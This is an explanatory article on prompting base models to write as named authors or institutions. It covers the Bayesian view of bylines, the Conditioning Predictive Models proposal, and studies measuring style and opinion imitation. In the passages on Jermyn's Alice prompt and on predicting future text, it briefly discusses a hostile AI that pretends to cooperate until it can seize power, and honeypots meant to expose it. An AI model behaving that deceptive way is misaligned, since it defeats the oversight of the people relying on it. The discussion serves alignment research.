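# Prompting Base Models to Write as Named Human Authors and Trusted Institutions

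## What does it mean to condition a base model on an author?

An author prompt is text that presents whatever follows it as the work of a named person or institution, such as a title with a researcher's name beneath it. The technique suits base models, which are language models trained only to predict the next piece of text and not yet trained to act as assistants. A base model continues a document based on patterns in its training data, so a page that opens under a chemist's name should continue roughly as that chemist's pages do. Some AI safety researchers took up the technique as a way to get useful work from a model by having it predict what humans would write, because they trusted humans more than AI systems.

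### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces a probability for every token that could follow. During pre-training, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a large collection of books, news, code and forum threads. To generate text, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

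This procedure does not make the model answer questions. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe giving Claude Opus 4.6, an assistant from the AI company Anthropic, a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that normally marks a user's message. The model continued with the closing brackets and metadata of a programming notebook instead of writing a poem, as if the request were a string inside a file. Opus 4.6 is not a base model, but in their experience its continuations outside the chat format look very similar to a base model's.

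Developers turn a base model into a chat assistant through post-training, in which they show the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and reinforce the replies they like. A base model can also act as a cruder assistant without post-training. In 2021 work that Marks and colleagues recount, Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before a user's question, which made another helpful reply the most likely continuation. An author prompt works the same way, except that the document makes the named author's writing the likely continuation.

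### The prompt as evidence

The same half-sentence continues one way in a tabloid and another way in a court judgment. A good predictor therefore has to use the prompt as evidence about what kind of document this is and who is writing it. Researchers call this conditioning: restricting a model's predictions to the cases that fit the evidence. With the possible authors written as *a*, the result is a mixture:

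P(text | prompt) = Σₐ P(a | prompt) × P(text | a, prompt)

The first factor is the probability that author *a* wrote the document, given the prompt. The second is the probability that this author would continue this document with this text.

Suppose an unsigned article on sleep and memory was written by either a neuroscientist or a health blogger, and that, given its opening paragraph, the probability is 0.2 for a neuroscientist and 0.8 for a blogger. (All the numbers here are invented.) A neuroscientist would use the phrase "sharp-wave ripples", a pattern of brain activity, in the next sentence with probability 0.10, and a blogger with probability 0.005. Some bloggers' articles carry a byline naming a professor of neuroscience, but such bylines are 36 times as common on neuroscientists' articles. Adding one therefore raises the odds that the writer is a neuroscientist from 1:4 to 9:1.

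| Prompt | Neuroscientist | Blogger | Probability of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without byline | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.024 |
| With byline | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0905 |

The phrase is now nearly four times as likely, although neither writer's habits have changed. The byline made it more likely entirely by changing the weights on the two writers, and it could change them only because it is more common on one writer's pages than on the other's.

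Once the phrase is in the text, it also becomes evidence about who is writing. In the unsigned article, it raises the neuroscientist's probability from 0.2 to 0.02/0.024, or about 0.83, and the model predicts the next sentence using that updated probability. So the inferred author, meaning the writer or mixture of writers that best describes the model's predictions, can change as the text grows, and a few clumsy sentences early on can make it differ from the author named at the top.

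The second factor is what an author is likely to write, which may be much worse than the best that author could write. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an essay from July 2022, gives the example of a predictor that, when asked for a great many paperclips, describes someone going to a shop to buy them. An author prompt yields, at best, a typical page by that author.

### A byline is an observation

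A prompt cannot set *a* directly and skip the inference. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains why with a thought experiment from Paul Christiano and colleagues. A model has learned to predict what a camera in a vault will show. If a thief is going to take the diamond and put a screen showing it in front of the lens, the correct prediction is a picture of a diamond, just as it would be if no thief came. The model predicts the camera's output, so the state of the vault affects the prediction only through what reaches the lens.

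Hubinger and colleagues argue that a language model's "camera" is the procedure that collected its training data. Somebody writes something, it reaches the internet, a scraper collects it, filters discard some of what was scraped, and a tokenizer splits up the rest. A prompt is one more thing the camera might have recorded. They call this an observation conditional, because it conditions on something visible, such as a name on a page, rather than on the fact that the name suggests. A prompt can therefore supply a byline, but whether the named author wrote the text remains an inference, as in the 36-to-1 ratio above.

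Better evidence of a text's source narrows this gap but doesn't close it. A developer could train a model on text with its web addresses attached, which would let a prompt condition on an article appearing at the *New York Times*'s address instead of on the newspaper's name. But the address is still only an observation, and somebody could fake or mislabel it.

What a model infers also depends on what its training data contain about the person. Their example is Evan Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might favour the explanation that he wanted to go home to his family. A model with a lot of information, including that he grew up in the Bay Area, might favour an earthquake. The same presumably applies to bylines, so an obscure name gives the model little information about the style or competence to expect.

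Hubinger and colleagues' paper includes a small example of an author prompt. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", OpenAI's model text-davinci-003 wrote that no single solution exists. When the heading began with "ARC Technical Report", a reference to the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. Hubinger and colleagues caution that this was a prediction of a report that *claims* to solve the problem, and that they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt at solving it. I would treat the example only as an illustration, because it used one sample per prompt and the model had been post-trained.

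### Why predict humans?

The proposal took shape in online posts in the summer of 2022. Hubinger had described a model that predicts well whatever it is conditioned on, and a prompt about an agent, Alice, whose output looks well-meaning. The puzzle was whether further conditions could reveal if Alice is deceptive. Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, began from a prompt in which Alice introduces herself as the world's best researcher in alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. That introduction would fit several writers, including the researcher Alice claims to be, an overconfident human who happened to do well on the test questions, and a hostile AI that is pretending to cooperate until it can seize power.

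For the overconfident Alice, Jermyn suggested giving the model more evidence, such as 132 theorems with her proofs. For the hostile Alice, he proposed "honeypots", conditions under which a hostile AI would gain by revealing itself. He conceded that these would miss an AI that acted against humans only in subtle ways. His other plan replaced Alice with ordinary people who have a great deal of time. In this plan, the model writes an alignment textbook published in the year 4000. The prompt describes the world that published it, which banned research into machine-learning capabilities in the year 2000, restricts computer chips and spends 2% of its income on alignment.

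A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that models able to simulate entire worlds were science fiction "even by LessWrong standards". That is a reasonable objection to the two-thousand-year plan, but an author prompt requires far less. The model only has to produce a familiar kind of document by a person or institution already in its training data.

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* followed on 18 July and credited the general strategy to a writer called Janus. On 21 July, Jermyn published a sequel about conditioning under restrictions, and by early 2023 he, Hubinger and three co-authors had developed the idea into the paper. Its basic proposal is to predict the most useful *human* outputs available, ideally from people doing complex tasks in a world without AIs.

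Predicted text takes on the character of its supposed author, so its safety depends on who that author is. Hubinger and colleagues consider text by humans, even rather unusual ones, fairly safe to sample from, but they don't think the same of text by AI systems. In their view, a model's modest ability gives no protection, just as nobody should take advice from a human who is doing their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write. Predicting text from the future is safe if dangerous AIs are unlikely to exist by then, but in that case the future was already safe. If they are likely to exist, they may have written the text being predicted, so conditioning lowers the risk only if it can pick out human authors.

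The authors judge human text to be "fairly safe" but offer no measurement to support this. Their claim is about malice and manipulation, and does not cover honest mistakes. Humans publish plenty of those, and a faithful prediction would include them.

### Is the model a predictor at all?

Conditioning a base model on an author assumes that the model is a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues list other accounts of what a large language model might be, from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive, power-seeking agent. They say that knowing only that a model was trained on prediction is not enough to do anything safely with it. Their approach requires a model that makes each output the best available prediction and never shapes early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. The model does not have to sum over possible authors explicitly. When a reader of the forum version questioned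 that part, Hubinger and colleagues replied that they did not expect literal Bayesian inference inside the network, and that such terms were "conceptual handles".

The assumption that a model purely predicts text is weaker after post-training. Marks and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one that it tends to refuse. The prompts ended just before the result. In one version, heads meant an exercise about dice and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. A pure predictor should give heads and tails equal probability, but Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias persisted across 50 variants. Sonnet 4.5's base model typically stayed near 50%.

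The assistant's preferences had influenced text meant to be the user's. They could presumably influence text meant to be a named author's too, which is a good reason to use a base model here. The even split rules out only one bias in the base model, and it does not establish that the model is a predictor in the full sense that the proposal needs.

### One author, or the world around the author?

The mixture formula treats the author as what the model must infer. Hubinger and colleagues think it implausible, at least for larger models, that a language model simulates a single actor at a time. What people write depends on their surroundings, such as what they have just read, who will read their work, and what happened that morning, so a predictor that modeled only the person would predict badly. Hubinger and colleagues do not expect the model to simulate everything perfectly either, because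 simulating things farther from the writer improves accuracy less. They suppose that it simulates the writer's immediate surroundings in the most detail.

The July 2022 essay goes further, describing a prompt as selecting among likely *worlds*. For example, given the opening of the last public broadcast before an asteroid strike, a strong model would write a continuation that reflects how society had changed by then and how long before impact the transmitters would fail.

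Marks and colleagues compare the base model to an author who has to keep the psychology of several characters in mind. In one example, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model has to account for Linda's beliefs, David's motives and the intentions of the story's implicit author. They describe base models as implicitly maintaining a distribution over hypotheses about a text's context, including what sort of author wrote it. This distribution is close to the first factor in the formula.

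Some of their evidence comes from models' internal activations. By their summary, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that traits such as "evil" or a tendency to make things up correspond to patterns in a model's activations, that these patterns cause the matching behaviour, and that both prompts and training can shift them. Lu and colleagues (2025) found that an axis associated with the Assistant's character already exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional humans. Models therefore seem to represent character traits and use them. None of this work tests whether a model has a comparable representation of a particular named researcher, or how much of the researcher's surroundings it represents too.

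The formula holds under both views, since the sum can run over whole situations, with the author as one component of each. The difference matters more in practice. The right name would be nearly enough for an author prompt if a model tracked only authors, but if it tracks situations, then the venue, the date and the intended readers also matter, as does how the name came to be on the page, including the possibility that somebody else put it there.

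## How is a prompt written so that it names an author or an institution?

An author prompt can be a single name or run to many pages, with a title, an address, samples of the author's work and a list of achievements. Each addition is further evidence about who is writing, and some additions make the intended author less likely.

Suppose somebody wants a research note on whether an afternoon nap helps people remember a list of words, written as the neuroscientist Helen Marsh would write it. Marsh is invented, but suppose a base model's training data contain sixty of her papers and many more pages about her.

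### A bare name

The shortest prompt is a single line, such as "Helen Marsh on naps and memory:". It makes Marsh's subjects and vocabulary more likely, but it doesn't establish that she is the writer, because journalists, students and conference organisers also write pages that name her. If four pages about Marsh open this way for every one by her, the odds that she is the writer are 1:4, and the model will usually produce something like a news item that mentions her in the third person.

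Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, gave an early account of why a name is useful in a prompt. Working with OpenAI's GPT-3, they suggested putting a moral question to Mahatma Gandhi, the novelist Ayn Rand or Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, instead of listing the criteria for a good answer. Each name brings biases and assumptions that would take paragraphs to describe. They called this a "memetic proxy", meaning a figure from the shared culture who stands in for a complicated instruction. They did not test the idea with any of these three names.

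They also warned that GPT-3's continuations reflect all the ways in which *anyone* might continue a prompt. A good prompt therefore has to fit the wanted continuation without also fitting unwanted ones. After the words "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, the most common failure was a second French sentence. To prevent this, they wrote a short scene in which a "masterful French translator" renders the phrase into English, which makes more French unlikely. On the larger of two models, this prompt scored slightly below one that consisted only of the two languages' names and colons, so the translator's mastery may have mattered less than the format.

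Reynolds and McDonell also tried having GPT-3 supply the name. In their "Expert Generator" prompt, a machine finds the person, living or dead, who is best qualified to answer a question. When the question was how to align artificial general intelligence, the machine's screen showed "Elon Musk". The story's narrator was surprised, having expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. The model had supplied a likely name for such a story, not necessarily that of the best-qualified person.

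### A document frame

A frame reproduces the top of the page on which the text would appear. Marsh's might look like this:

```
RESEARCH NOTE

Do afternoon naps protect word lists from forgetting?

Helen Marsh
Sleep Laboratory, University of Northwick
14 March 2019

1. Background
```

News items rarely begin this way. If the frame is 40 times as common on Marsh's own notes as on pages about her, the odds that she is the writer rise from 1:4 to 10:1. "Research Note" also suggests a length and a tone, the affiliation distinguishes her from other people called Helen Marsh, and the date limits which findings she could cite. The numbered heading makes body text the likely continuation. If the frame stopped at the date, the model might produce more front matter instead.

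A title or date can also make a prompt read as a joke or as fiction. Hubinger and colleagues point out that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit an April Fools' post as well as a serious prompt. When they asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. Its judgments were erratic, and it could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. Hubinger and colleagues tentatively concluded that the model treated text from the future as fiction. A date well within the period covered by the training data is therefore safer for Marsh's note.

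A web address could go above the title, but it would probably help less if the developer removed addresses from the training pages, because the model would have had little chance to learn which address goes with which kind of text.

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on text with such labels. Every stretch of text began with a "control code" for its source, such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews, and for one large collection of web pages they also kept each page's address at the start. Users could then prompt the model with invented addresses. Given a CNN address ending in "us-president-meets-british-pm", it wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair when the address contained the date September 2007, Barack Obama and David Cameron for 2014, and Donald Trump and Theresa May for 2018. When the address contained the words "star-spotted", the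 model wrote about astronomy for CNN's site and about the actress Winona Ryder for an entertainment site. The Ryder story included a reporter's byline.

The addresses produced text set in roughly the right period, but it contained factual errors. Blair had left office in June 2007, and the 2018 story described Trump and May meeting for the first time, although they had already met in January 2017. CTRL had no codes for individual authors either. Keskar and colleagues mentioned labelling books by author, title and chapter only as a possible extension.

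*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a model with an explicit author field, built to study machine-written disinformation. Grover treats a news article as five fields: the site's domain, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. The researchers randomly split each article's fields into two groups, sometimes leaving fields out, and trained the model to predict one group after the other. A user can therefore supply any of the fields and generate the rest. In the paper's example, the user gives a domain, a date and a headline, and Grover writes the body and then makes up an author to fit.

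Zellers and colleagues measured how much the fields help by using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. Supplying all the other fields lowered the perplexity of the body by 0.6 to 0.9 points, and the largest Grover reached 8.7. The measurement does not isolate the effect of the authors' names, and the headline may account for most of the drop, since it states what the article is about.

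### Naming an institution

A prompt can name an organisation in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 two prompts, one with an organisation's name and one without. Given only the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists, then advised defining the system's goals and developing a framework with ethical considerations. With "ARC Technical Report:" before the heading, the model wrote that it would present the full solution along with a set of principles and strategies, but the printed passage includes none of them.

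Each output was the first that Hubinger and colleagues obtained, and they sampled at temperature zero, which always selects the most probable token. They originally used a future date instead of "ARC Technical Report", but dropped the date after further tests made them doubt that its effect was real.

They also tried some of these prompts on davinci, which, unlike text-davinci-003, was a base model with only pre-training. At temperature zero it mostly repeated itself or recited memorised passages, although it too seemed to assign a low probability to an actual solution following the bare title. They cautioned that the second prompt describes only a report that claims a solution, so a better prediction of that report could simply be a more confident introduction.

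The comparison also changes two things at once. "ARC" names an institution, while "Technical Report" names a kind of document, one that generally states what it presents. A third prompt with "Technical Report:" alone would have shown how much of the change came from the institution, but Hubinger and colleagues don't report one.

### Genuine passages

The next version of Marsh's prompt places three of her earlier notes, each with its own frame, above the unfinished one. The earlier notes show how long her sentences are, whether she reports the size of an effect, and how quickly she dismisses a small experiment. For an obscure author, such notes may supply more evidence than the rest of the training data. If a series like this is five times as common above another note by Marsh as above any other text, the odds that she is the writer rise from 10:1 to 50:1.

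A single sample in the prompt can make the output worse. In their translation tests, Reynolds and McDonell found that adding one worked example to the plain prompt lowered the larger model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 33.3 to 27.6. Ten examples brought the score back to 33.4. They concluded from the outputs that the model had treated the lone example as part of a continuing narrative and carried its content into the next sentence.

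The same could happen with Marsh's notes. If the only sample is her note on caffeine, the model may mention coffee in the note on naps. Several notes on different subjects make her style the pattern to continue, especially if the layout shows that they are separate items in a series.

### A record of achievement

A prompt can also state that Marsh has published sixty papers and won a national prize. This is evidence of competence, but it is more typical of a newspaper profile or a prize citation than of the top of a research note. If such a statement is ten times as common on pages about Marsh as on pages by her, adding it lowers the odds that she is the writer from 50:1 to 5:1. The same facts lower the odds less where a real note would include them, such as in a list of earlier notes in the series.

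The record matters most when the author does not exist, as with Jermyn's Alice. Her prompt in *Conditioning Generative Models* has a part headed "Observations", which describes the world, and a part headed "Text", which the model continues. In the basic version, the observations are empty, and the text contains Alice's self-introduction and the start of an interview with her. When the 132 proofs are included, they go in the observations. Few people who only overrate themselves could have produced them, so they make it more likely that the author is a capable mathematician. They make it more likely that she is a capable *alignment researcher* only to the extent that the two abilities are correlated.

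Whoever writes the prompt has to supply Alice's proofs, so the prompt can include only theorems that humans have already proved. These cannot show that Alice is better than the best humans. Jermyn therefore proposed a second version, which reports that Alice has solved 47 open problems and that three proof-checking programs and seven well-regarded researchers have confirmed her solutions. This version leaves out the proofs, so its writer does not need to know them. But a report of proofs is weaker evidence than the proofs themselves, and it would also be consistent with Alice having deceived the checkers. To address this, Jermyn suggested beginning the interview by asking Alice for some of the proofs and then checking them. A model that cannot prove the theorems will fail this test, regardless of how Alice is described.

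When a prompt names a real person such as Marsh, the model's expectations come from everything in the training data by her and about her, including her mistakes and the limits of what she has done. The training data contain no such material for Alice, so the model's expectations of her have to come from the prompt and from what is generally true of people with records like hers. The prompt's writer can therefore credit her with achievements that no human has, which would contradict the training data if she were a real researcher. But an unprecedented record is also improbable, and it gives more weight to other explanations, such as the hostile AI on Jermyn's list of possible Alices.

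### Continuing a page or playing a part

Someone using a chat model would more likely write "You are Helen Marsh, a neuroscientist. Write a research note on naps and memory." Post-training makes this an instruction to the Assistant, an AI character that then imitates Marsh. The imitation may keep the Assistant's own habits of caution or layout. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to avoid this, and their objection to predicting AI systems also applies to the common practice of having a model continue after the label "AI:".

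A base model treats the same sentence only as the opening of a document. Similar sentences appear in second-person stories, role-playing games and collections of prompts, so the model might continue with a scene in a laboratory or another instruction about Marsh's style. Hubinger and colleagues describe a related failure, in which a model treats its input as an unfinished prompt and predicts how a person would extend it.

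Reynolds and McDonell similarly warn that if a prompt tells GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and point out the user's mistakes, it might just as easily write a comic dialogue in which one speaker always tells the other he is wrong and grows increasingly exasperated. They recommend a conversation between a teacher and a student, because that situation already implies the desired behaviour. The Alice prompt, laid out as an interview transcript, follows the same principle.

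An instruction does have the advantage that it can state a requirement no finished page would mention, such as "ignore experiments with fewer than fifty participants". In a document, the requirement has to take a form that belongs there, perhaps a line from the journal's rules for contributors.

### Fine-tuning on an author's writings

Hubinger and colleagues count fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, as another way to condition a model. A developer could fine-tune the base model on Marsh's sixty papers, still training it to predict the next token. The model would then be more likely to use her vocabulary and habits, even without her name or any of her notes in the prompt. The developer would still have to supply the opening of the note on naps.

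They also include reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards some outputs more than others, if the training penalises departures from the base model's predictions. Write π(x) for the base model's probability of a text *x*, r(x) for the reward and β for the weight of the penalty. Ideally, the training ends with a model whose probabilities are

π′(x) ∝ π(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

This has the same form as updating on evidence. The base model supplies the starting probabilities, and the reward determines how far to raise or lower each one. If readers score drafts for their resemblance to Marsh's work and β is 0.5, a one-point lead in score multiplies a draft's probability relative to the other draft's by e², or about 7.4. A text that had zero probability under the base model stays at zero. The method can impose conditions that no fixed opening expresses, such as never describing violence.

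It is harder to tell which condition the training has imposed. Marsh's sixty papers are all about sleep, and they were written with co-authors and edited by journals. A model trained on them could learn her personal style, the conventions of sleep research, or the prose of journal articles in general. The results would look much alike in a note on naps but differ in a note on school starting times. With an author prompt, the user can at least read the evidence the model was given.

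### Base models to try it on

Chat models are unsuitable for these experiments, and so are many models sold as base models. According to *Trinity Large*, Arcee AI's announcement of a model family released in January 2026, most "base" releases have some instruction data mixed in. Arcee AI therefore published Trinity-Large-TrueBase, a snapshot of its 400-billion-parameter model after 10 trillion tokens of training and before it had seen any such data. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 800 gigabytes, so the model needs a server. Some of its training text is also synthetic. DatologyAI, which prepared the data, generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the full 17-trillion-token run, largely by having models rephrase existing material. Arcee AI does not give the synthetic share of the first 10 trillion.

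The research institute Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, with base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. InfoQ (2025) reported that the release includes the training datasets. A user could therefore search them for a researcher's papers before expecting a model to imitate her. Wolfe writes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that the base models also went through "midtraining on targeted data", so they too were trained on more than a plain sample of the web.

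Talkie-1930-13b-base, a 13-billion-parameter model by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, has the smallest training set. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) explains that they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. It would have no information about Helen Marsh, but Bertrand Russell, for example, had published a great deal by then, and no language model could have written any of the training text. The collection page for *talkie 13b* by talkie-lm also lists a modern base model with the same architecture and amount of training computation, so one could give both models an identical page headed with Russell's name and compare the results.

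## How closely does the output resemble the person named?

A note written under Helen Marsh's name could resemble her work in three ways. It could have her style, such as her long sentences and her habit of reporting effect sizes. It could express her opinions, for example that naps help memory less than most of her colleagues believe. Or it could reason as she would, perhaps by noticing that the nappers in an experiment had also slept longer the night before. A text can resemble an author in one of these ways without the others. For example, a parody can copy her style while expressing absurd opinions, and a ticked box on a questionnaire can match her opinion without showing her style.

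Style, opinions and reasoning each need a different test. For style, researchers have readers, or a program trained on the author's texts, compare the output with the author's real writing. The texts must cover the same topic, because topic alone can identify an author. For opinions, researchers put the same questions to the model and the person, and ideally ask the person twice to see how consistent the answers are. A test of reasoning would give the model and the person a new problem and compare their steps and mistakes as well as their answers.

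### A model of Daniel Dennett

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, 2023) describes an early experiment with a base model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his cooperation. Dennett was famous enough that GPT-3's original training data probably contained a lot by and about him. The researchers asked him ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best. Participants then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

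Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer from among four machine-written ones 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had predicted 80%. The experts chose each machine answer about 12% of the time on average. On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the machine answers more often than Dennett's own.

An expert in this test could reject an answer either because Dennett wouldn't phrase it that way or because he wouldn't believe it, so the score alone cannot show whether the model failed to match his style or his opinions. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, which suggests that many of the model's failures could be spotted without specialist knowledge. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

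### Established novelists

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested writing quality and style separately. They used three chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. The models' training data presumably covered these authors well. Each prompt contained 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style, an outline of a genuine passage and a limit of 450 words. Writers from leading American creative-writing programs received the same instructions. In the style test, readers saw one human imitation, one AI imitation and the genuine passage, and chose the imitation that better captured the author.

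When the models had only the prompt, 28 readers from the writing programs strongly preferred the human imitations. Their odds of choosing the AI text were 0.16 times their odds of choosing the human text, so they chose the AI text in roughly 29% of comparisons. A second group of 516 college-educated general readers had no significant preference on style.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using the author's complete works except the passages in the test. This reversed the result. The trained readers now chose the AI text for style an estimated 74% of the time, and the general readers 80%.

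The experiment compared the AI's output with human imitations of Atwood, so it does not show that readers would mistake the output for her own work. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers gave the human writers 20 excerpts and the fine-tuned models everything an author had written.

Fine-tuning may have helped partly by removing chatbot habits. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. How much an author had written made almost no difference to the result. That would make sense if fine-tuning mainly had to remove the models' usual prose style, which might not take many books.

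A base model should have less of that style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared models' writing with a varied collection of human texts, and the base version of Llama 3.1 did best overall. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) offers weaker support. It compared four small base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found higher stylistic divergence after tuning in three of the four pairs, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With so few pairs, it could easily have missed a real effect. Neither paper tested imitations of named authors.

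Fine-tuning does not always preserve quality either. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) studies author style in abstracts, which are closer to Marsh's research note than a novel is. Sample texts in the prompt failed to convey an author's style. A classifier attributed 49.8% of the fine-tuned model's outputs to the right author, the highest share of any method. But the preference rate, the main measure of quality, fell to 38.1%, compared with 97.9% for a prompt without samples. Adjusting the model's internal activations instead gave a lower attribution share, 34.5%, but kept the preference rate at 94.3%.

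### Ordinary writers

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well six chat models imitated 400 everyday writers, using news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. They gave each model five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and asked for a new version of that text. The models had to work from the samples, and probably had little other information about most of the writers.

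The researchers trained one kind of program to name the likely author and another to judge whether two texts had the same author. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with and without the five samples:

| Genre | Candidate authors | True author in top five: with samples | Without | Judged same author: with samples | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 50 | 92.2% | 87.7% | 97.4% | 93.9% |
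| Email | 150 | 59.6% | 28.9% | 96.4% | 86.0% |
| Forums | 100 | 35.6% | 19.1% | 65.9% | 53.3% |
| Blogs | 100 | 44.3% | 19.6% | 21.3% | 10.4% |

The news scores are less impressive when compared with the scores for articles written without any samples. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the success to subject matter, since each journalist covers different topics and the summary includes the topic. The samples helped more with emails and blogs, but the program still matched only about a fifth of the imitated blog posts to the right person.

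Using ten samples instead of two made little difference. In another version, the researchers also gave the model the opening of the genuine text, up to 50 words, to continue. A second AI detector, GPTZero, then classified 22.1% of the forum posts as human, up from 10.9%, but the authorship results were mixed. This version resembles an author prompt that starts with a genuine passage, except that the models were chat models.

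Newer chat models have not clearly solved the problem. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) selected 100 Amazon reviewers with especially consistent styles. They gave six models three reviews by each person, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. A program measured how far the result was from the person's genuine reviews. An imitation counted as a success if the distance was below the threshold that best separated pairs of texts by the same author from pairs by different authors. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

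Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the simpler prompt, the researchers found 743 exact sentence matches between its reviews and the samples, compared with 58 between different reviews by the same people. Telling Gemini not to copy reduced the number only to 690. In one near-copy, it changed "fitbit" to "the developers" in a reviewer's complaint that "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". A note generated from a prompt containing Marsh's earlier notes may therefore repeat her old sentences, so it is worth checking for them.

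Gupta and Ishihara also found that five of the six models imitated a reviewer more closely when the reviewer's own samples were more like one another. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference.

### Why a famous author should be easier

When a model has only a few pages by someone to learn from, its best prediction stays close to what similar people write. With more pages, the prediction can get closer to how that person writes.

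A simple estimate shows the effect. Suppose sleep researchers on average mention a study's sample size in 4% of their sentences, but Marsh does so in 20%. Give the group average the weight of 300 sentences, and let *n* be the number of Marsh's sentences in the training data:

estimated rate = (300 × 0.04 + *n* × 0.20) / (300 + *n*)

With 100 sentences by Marsh, the estimate is 8%, so a note under her name would still read much like any sleep researcher's. With 10,000 sentences, it is about 19.5%. (The numbers are invented, and a language model does not carry out this calculation explicitly.)

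Famous authors have further advantages. People quote them, review them and describe their style, so the training data connect their names with their writing many times. A specialist may have published only a few papers, mostly with co-authors, and may share a name with someone better known. Genuine samples in the prompt can partly make up for this, but the results for bloggers and reviewers suggest that a handful often isn't enough.

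Wang and colleagues say that public figures are easier to imitate because they have left more text online. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Comparing their bloggers with Chakrabarty's novelists would not show how much fame matters either, because the models, genres and measures all differ. Even with Atwood's fame and 20 excerpts, the prompted chat models were not good enough for the trained readers.

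### Opinions

A "digital twin" is a model that predicts one person's answers from data about that person. Park and colleagues (2024) built twins of members of the public from interviews, using GPT-4o, a chat model. Because the participants were not public figures, the model had to rely mainly on the data supplied. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), Park's team divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the participant answered the same questions two weeks apart. If a person repeats 80% of their answers and the twin matches 60%, the twin scores 0.75.

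On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, the twins scored 0.83 with interviews and 0.86 with survey answers added. They scored 0.74 with only demographic information, so most of the accuracy came from knowing what kind of person was answering. The same could happen with an author prompt. The model might get Marsh's opinions right wherever sleep researchers agree, and get them wrong where she disagrees with her field. Those disagreements may be the reason for naming her.

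The twins scored only 0.66 on economic games, in which participants make choices instead of stating attitudes. A larger project, Twin-2K-500, collected more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports 71.7% accuracy for its twins, or about 88% of the participants' own consistency, but they reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. A model can therefore predict most individual answers correctly and still miss the pattern an experiment is designed to detect.

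These tests also use questions with fixed answers, whereas a model given an author prompt has to write a whole document and select which opinions to include.

### Reasoning, and the voice of an institution

None of these experiments tests whether a model reasons as the named person would. The Dennett experiment comes closest, but his answers and the model's were short, and a short answer can give a conclusion without the reasoning behind it.

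One possible test would use peer review. Marsh and several other sleep researchers would each list their objections to the same manuscripts, and a model would do so under Marsh's name. If the model's objections matched her colleagues' as often as they matched hers, it would have imitated a competent sleep researcher, not Marsh in particular. The manuscripts would have to be new and unpublished, because otherwise the model might recall what she had published about them.

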